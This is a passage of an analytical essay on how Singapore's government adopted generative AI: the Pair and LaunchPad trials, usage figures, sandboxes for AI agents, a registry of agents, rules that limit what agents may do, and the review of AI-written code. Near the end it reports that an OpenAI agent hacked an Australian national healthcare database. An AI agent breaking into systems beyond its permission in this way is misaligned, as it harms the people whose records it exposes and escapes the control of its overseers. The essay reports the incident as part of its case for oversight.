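The officer's responsibility does not settle who compensates the resident. In its answer to Valerie Lee, MDDI did not explain what happens when an officer sends out a false reply. An officer who recklessly mishandles government data can go to prison, but no comparable penalty has been found for carelessly passing on a false AI-written answer. Civil service discipline might make other officers more careful, but it would not compensate the resident. If everyone had taken reasonable care, the resident would probably bear the loss.

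## Speed against caution, from the 2023 trials to AI agents in 2026

Adopting AI before anyone knows its risks could leave a resident with an uncompensated loss. Chan's known remarks are more about the harm of adopting technology late. Lim reported that at the Google Cloud summit on 31 May 2023, Chan praised the government for recognising that slow adoption would set it back by a decade. He gave commercial cloud as his example and said that industry and regulators had to work together. The cloud migration shows that a cautious government can move most of its eligible systems in about five years, but not how much harm waiting would have done. Chan is not known to have explained the basis for the estimate of a decade.

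He gave a better reason in an earlier interview, GovInsider's *How can Singapore's GovTech stay Number One?* The work was easy at first, he said, because there was someone to follow, but at the top "you have no-one to follow". A government in that position cannot wait for other governments to make mistakes first, but it can still learn from companies, as Giam tried to do when he raised Samsung's leak in Parliament.

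### Chan's conditions for moving fast

Chan described his method most fully to AWS: "Think big, start small, but move really fast." He blamed slow government on the size of its projects. The public will notice if a project costing $100 million or more fails, so officials play safe and pass the responsibility to contractors. By the time the contractors deliver, the officials have probably moved to another post. He preferred to give a team with a good idea perhaps $50,000 and three months. If the prototype did not work, he stopped it and the team had to examine what went wrong. If it showed promise, the team got more money and time. After six to nine months, the team had to find an agency that would use the product and pay part of the cost. Fifty such trials would initially cost $2.5 million, a fortieth of the cost of a $100 million project.

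His example was an app that alerts trained volunteers to medical emergencies nearby. A patient in cardiac arrest has ten minutes, and an ambulance at rush hour covers only 2 to 2.5 kilometres in that time, so three people built the app in about four months. It began with about 100 volunteers and grew to about 130,000. The team later learned that panicking callers gave the wrong address, and added an emergency call button. It would probably not have discovered this problem by planning for longer. The first version could also do little harm, because the ambulance was coming anyway.

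Chan described the move to the cloud in the same way, saying it began with public websites because nobody objected to putting public information there. So he wanted to move quickly within a cheap trial that somebody could stop, and to leave the most sensitive data until last.

He did not mention AI in that interview, and his method fits AI imperfectly. An app's failure is usually obvious, but a chatbot that writes fluent, false replies can look like a success after three months unless someone checks them. Offering a working chatbot to another 10,000 officers also costs relatively little, so an agency can expand a small trial before it has finished checking the replies.

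Chan's position seems not to have changed. A 2021 EY podcast with him, from a year before ChatGPT, has nearly the same slogan for its title, *Start small, act fast and think big to digitally transform government*. In *Digital government excellence*, a book of interviews with twenty digital leaders, Sikkut asked Chan about starting with small steps, his time frame and his choice of cloud, but did not mention AI in any of the questions. The interview probably predates 2023, since Sikkut addresses him as GovTech's deputy chief executive.

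Chan's later remarks call for some caution because of where he made them. The May 2023 summit was Google's own event, and a photograph in Yeo's *Singapore partners with Google Cloud to accelerate national AI strategy* shows him on stage there with Google executives and the Deputy Prime Minister. The caption in Newswav's *Collaboration Between Smart Nation and Digital Government Office and Google Cloud* gives both his titles, one of which is senior adviser to the Economic Development Board. The board's managing director told an AWS conference in 2023 that it wanted Singapore to be a thriving hub for AI innovation, according to Hirdaramani's *Our top priority is to be AI-forward as a nation* (2023). Praise for fast adoption therefore suited both the host and one of Chan's employers, and a vendor's event is a poor place to learn which trials failed. But Chan had argued for speed before he joined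 the board, so the advisory job does not explain his view.

### The trials of 2023

The government moved fast. In April 2023, while it was still preparing the AI platform with Google, GovTech opened LaunchPad, a website where officers from any agency could try AI prototypes, find finished tools and propose their own ideas.

LaunchPad worked rather like Chan's funnel, though no source credits him with it. Microsoft's *GovTech's LaunchPad ignites AI innovation across Singapore's Public Sector* reported over 3,000 monthly users, more than 400 ideas and 20 prototypes by 2024, so about one idea in 20 became something officers could try. One idea, from a polytechnic lecturer, became Appraiser, which helps teachers write testimonials for students and had produced more than 40,000 of them. Microsoft supplied the models behind LaunchPad and had an interest in describing it favourably. It did not report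 how many testimonials contained false statements about a student, which would show whether the trial had worked.

On 24 July 2023 the government and Google announced a larger effort, AI Trailblazers, to find 100 uses for generative AI in 100 days. Agencies and companies would attend compulsory workshops and build prototypes in sandboxes, test environments kept apart from live systems. Chan's office ran the agencies' sandbox on the Google platform, according to Hirdaramani's *100 solutions in 100 days* (2023). A sandbox lets a team make mistakes before anyone relies on the result, so the government could start without knowing all the risks. The 100-day limit also put pressure on teams to finish. Two years later Teo credited the programme with "good momentum", but she did not say in that speech how many prototypes had gone into use.

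In a bolder plan from the same launch, GovTech staff said they would move the public service's 88 chatbots from fixed decision trees to language models by the end of 2023, and had already moved seven. These included chatbots that answer the public, such as the housing board's. Hirdaramani reported that development time had fallen from 30 to 40 hours to three. Nine days earlier, Weng had promised extra care with services for the public. Faster development is compatible with that promise if GovTech used some of the saved time for testing, but the staff gave no error rate for the old or new chatbots.

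### How many officers use Pair

Since Puthucheary announced the pilot of Pair in February 2023, officials have published several figures for its use, which measure different things.

By July 2023 over 4,000 civil servants were using Pair for writing, according to Hirdaramani, who did not say how often they used it. About a third of the 150,000 public officers used it regularly, Teo (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*. In November 2025 MDDI (2025) told Parliament that about 80% had used it, which includes anyone who tried it once. By June 2026 more than half of officers used it regularly, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). The figure for August 2026 was almost 70%, but it covers AI tools of every kind.

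| Date | Measure | Share of officers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| July 2023 | Using Pair, frequency not stated | 3% | over 4,000 |
| August 2025 | Regular users of Pair | one third | 50,000 |
| November 2025 | Had used Pair at least once | 80% | 120,000 |
| June 2026 | Regular users of Pair | over half | over 75,000 |
| August 2026 | Regular users of any AI tool | almost 70% | almost 105,000 |

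Regular use of Pair grew by at least half between August 2025 and June 2026, the only two dates for which the figures measure the same thing. The figures of 4,000 for 2023 and 120,000 for 2025 may not be comparable, because the first may count regular users and the second everyone who has tried Pair at least once.

Compulsory training came later than the tools. The government made a course on AI's uses and limits compulsory in October 2025, MDDI said, when about 50,000 officers already used Pair regularly. Optional courses also exist, and in its 2023 guidelines the government had told everyone to check AI's work.

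Officers were also building their own chatbots for jobs such as answering staff questions or explaining procurement rules. They had built about 18,000 by late August 2025 and over 20,000 by early November, or roughly 200 more each week. With so many being added, the testing that MDDI described to Parliament probably covers the platform used to build them and leaves officers to test their own chatbots.

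### AI agents, the test environment and the registry

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. An officer can delete a false sentence from Pair's draft before anyone else sees it, but an agent may have filled in a licence application, booked an inspection and e-mailed three agencies before the officer looks. Approving every step would use up much of the time the agent saves, but an officer who reviews only the result may be too late to stop a mistake.

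In August 2025 Teo announced that GovTech and Google would set up a sandbox for agents. Agencies would get early access to Project Mariner, a Google tool that plans and carries out tasks on a computer, and would assess the risks, develop protections and share what they learned. Teo said the government first needed to understand how agents work and why they make mistakes. She left open what agents may do, when a human should step in, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. She imagined agents guiding businesses through licensing and helping social workers with clients' paperwork. The Star later described these uses as experiments already under way, but in her speech they were only possibilities. No published results from the sandbox have been found.

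By 2025 Goh held Chan's old title, and no remark by Chan on agents has been found. In June 2026 Goh described GovTech's main answer to Teo's questions, a set of tools called AI Assistant Desk that is meant to give every officer a secure digital assistant. It includes a registry that records who owns each agent and what it does. It also has rules that could stop agents from deleting files or e-mailing people outside government, and could limit the number of recipients per message. The rules stay in place when an agency swaps one company's AI tool for another's.

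If an agent sends 500 residents the wrong appointment date, the registry lets GovTech find the agent and its owner, but only after the messages have gone out. A ban on outside e-mail would prevent the mistake even if no officer was watching, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job. Agencies will want to loosen such rules for the most useful agents, which are also the ones that can do the most damage. The registry also cannot track an agent that an officer runs without registering it, and GovTech has not said whether government computers block unregistered agents.

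Some officers were testing the desk in June, and GovTech planned a wider release later in 2026. No report of that release has been found.

### Code that accumulates faster than people can read it

AI-written code raises a similar problem. An agent can write 3,000 lines in minutes, but a careful reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need ten hours to check them. If a team skips the review, faults can sit in the program for years before an unusual case triggers one.

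At an industry event in May 2026, GovTech's chief technology officer, Chang Sau Sheong, proposed classifying code much as the government already classifies data. GovInsider's account of the speech doesn't list any grades. Grades for code would be harder to define than grades for data. A document is dangerous mainly because of what it reveals, but a short program containing no secrets can still wipe a database or miscalculate a subsidy. A useful scheme would therefore have to grade code by what it can do as well as what it reveals. A page of library opening hours might then need only an automatic check, while an engineer might need to read every line of a program that decides who gets a benefit.

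GovTech already has an AI tool that reviews code for bugs, security weaknesses and breaches of its rules. Such a tool can keep up with the agents, but it may miss the same errors they do. GovTech is also exploring formal verification, which proves mathematically that code does exactly what its specification requires. The proof would not catch an error in the specification itself, such as an officer setting the wrong income ceiling.

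In May, most agencies were still experimenting with coding assistants, the second of the five levels of automation that Chang described, so they were some way from using agents that build software together. Chang seemed more worried about officers with no technical training who now build their own tools. He called this a Pandora's box because such people "might not know what they're dabbling with". They are also the least able to grade their own code correctly.

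### Whether checking has kept up

Pair's quick start looks justified. Officers could already reach ChatGPT in early 2023, so a long wait would have left them with a public tool or none. Much of the work is also fairly harmless. Civil Service College's *AI in the Public Service* argues that most government tasks are not high risk and that agencies can sort the rest by level of danger. The rise in regular use suggests that officers find Pair helpful, but it does not show that Pair's answers are right. The government has published far more about use than about errors.

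Speed can also help with checking. The Star reported that GovTech began using automated tools in January 2026 to attack its own systems and find weaknesses, and that it is developing an AI tool to do this on some 2,000 systems that hold citizens' data. A manual test can take a couple of months, and Goh said a system tested yearly is "only secure once a year". But these tests look for ways to break in, so they would miss a program that is secure but pays people the wrong amount.

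The worry that use has outrun checking is more serious with agents. In July 2026 Teo said that their errors and risks were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). That is a good reason to run trials rather than give agents to everybody. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia and allied countries had already advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Paperwork for social aid, one of the uses Teo imagined, would probably be too sensitive, because it can include a family's income and health.

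Then an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database, the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Teo told Parliament on 6 October that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised agent (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). This is the best published evidence for Singapore's approach, but it covers only attacks that somebody noticed and leaves out mistakes by the agents that agencies are trying out themselves.

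The government's response suggests that it does not think its present rules are enough:

- On 6 October Teo said that stronger safeguards for high-risk uses were under study, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).
- The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that existing guidelines applied to agents but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them, while agencies continued their trials.
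- Singapore and other countries asked the large AI companies for full and immediate transparency, according to Chee (2026), in *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*.
- On 14 October the government released a starter kit for testing agents, which checks the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*.
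- On 4 November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told Parliament that safeguards and standards for wider use were still in development, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

Agencies have been trying out agents while the government works out the rules. This is sensible in a sandbox, where the trials are supposed to inform the rules, and it is close to what Chan recommended. It would be much harder to defend if agents were released to 150,000 officers. Before a release on that scale, GovTech could use the registry to count how often its rules blocked an agent and how often an officer had to undo an agent's actions. Publishing those counts would let outsiders judge the agents by something other than how many people use them.
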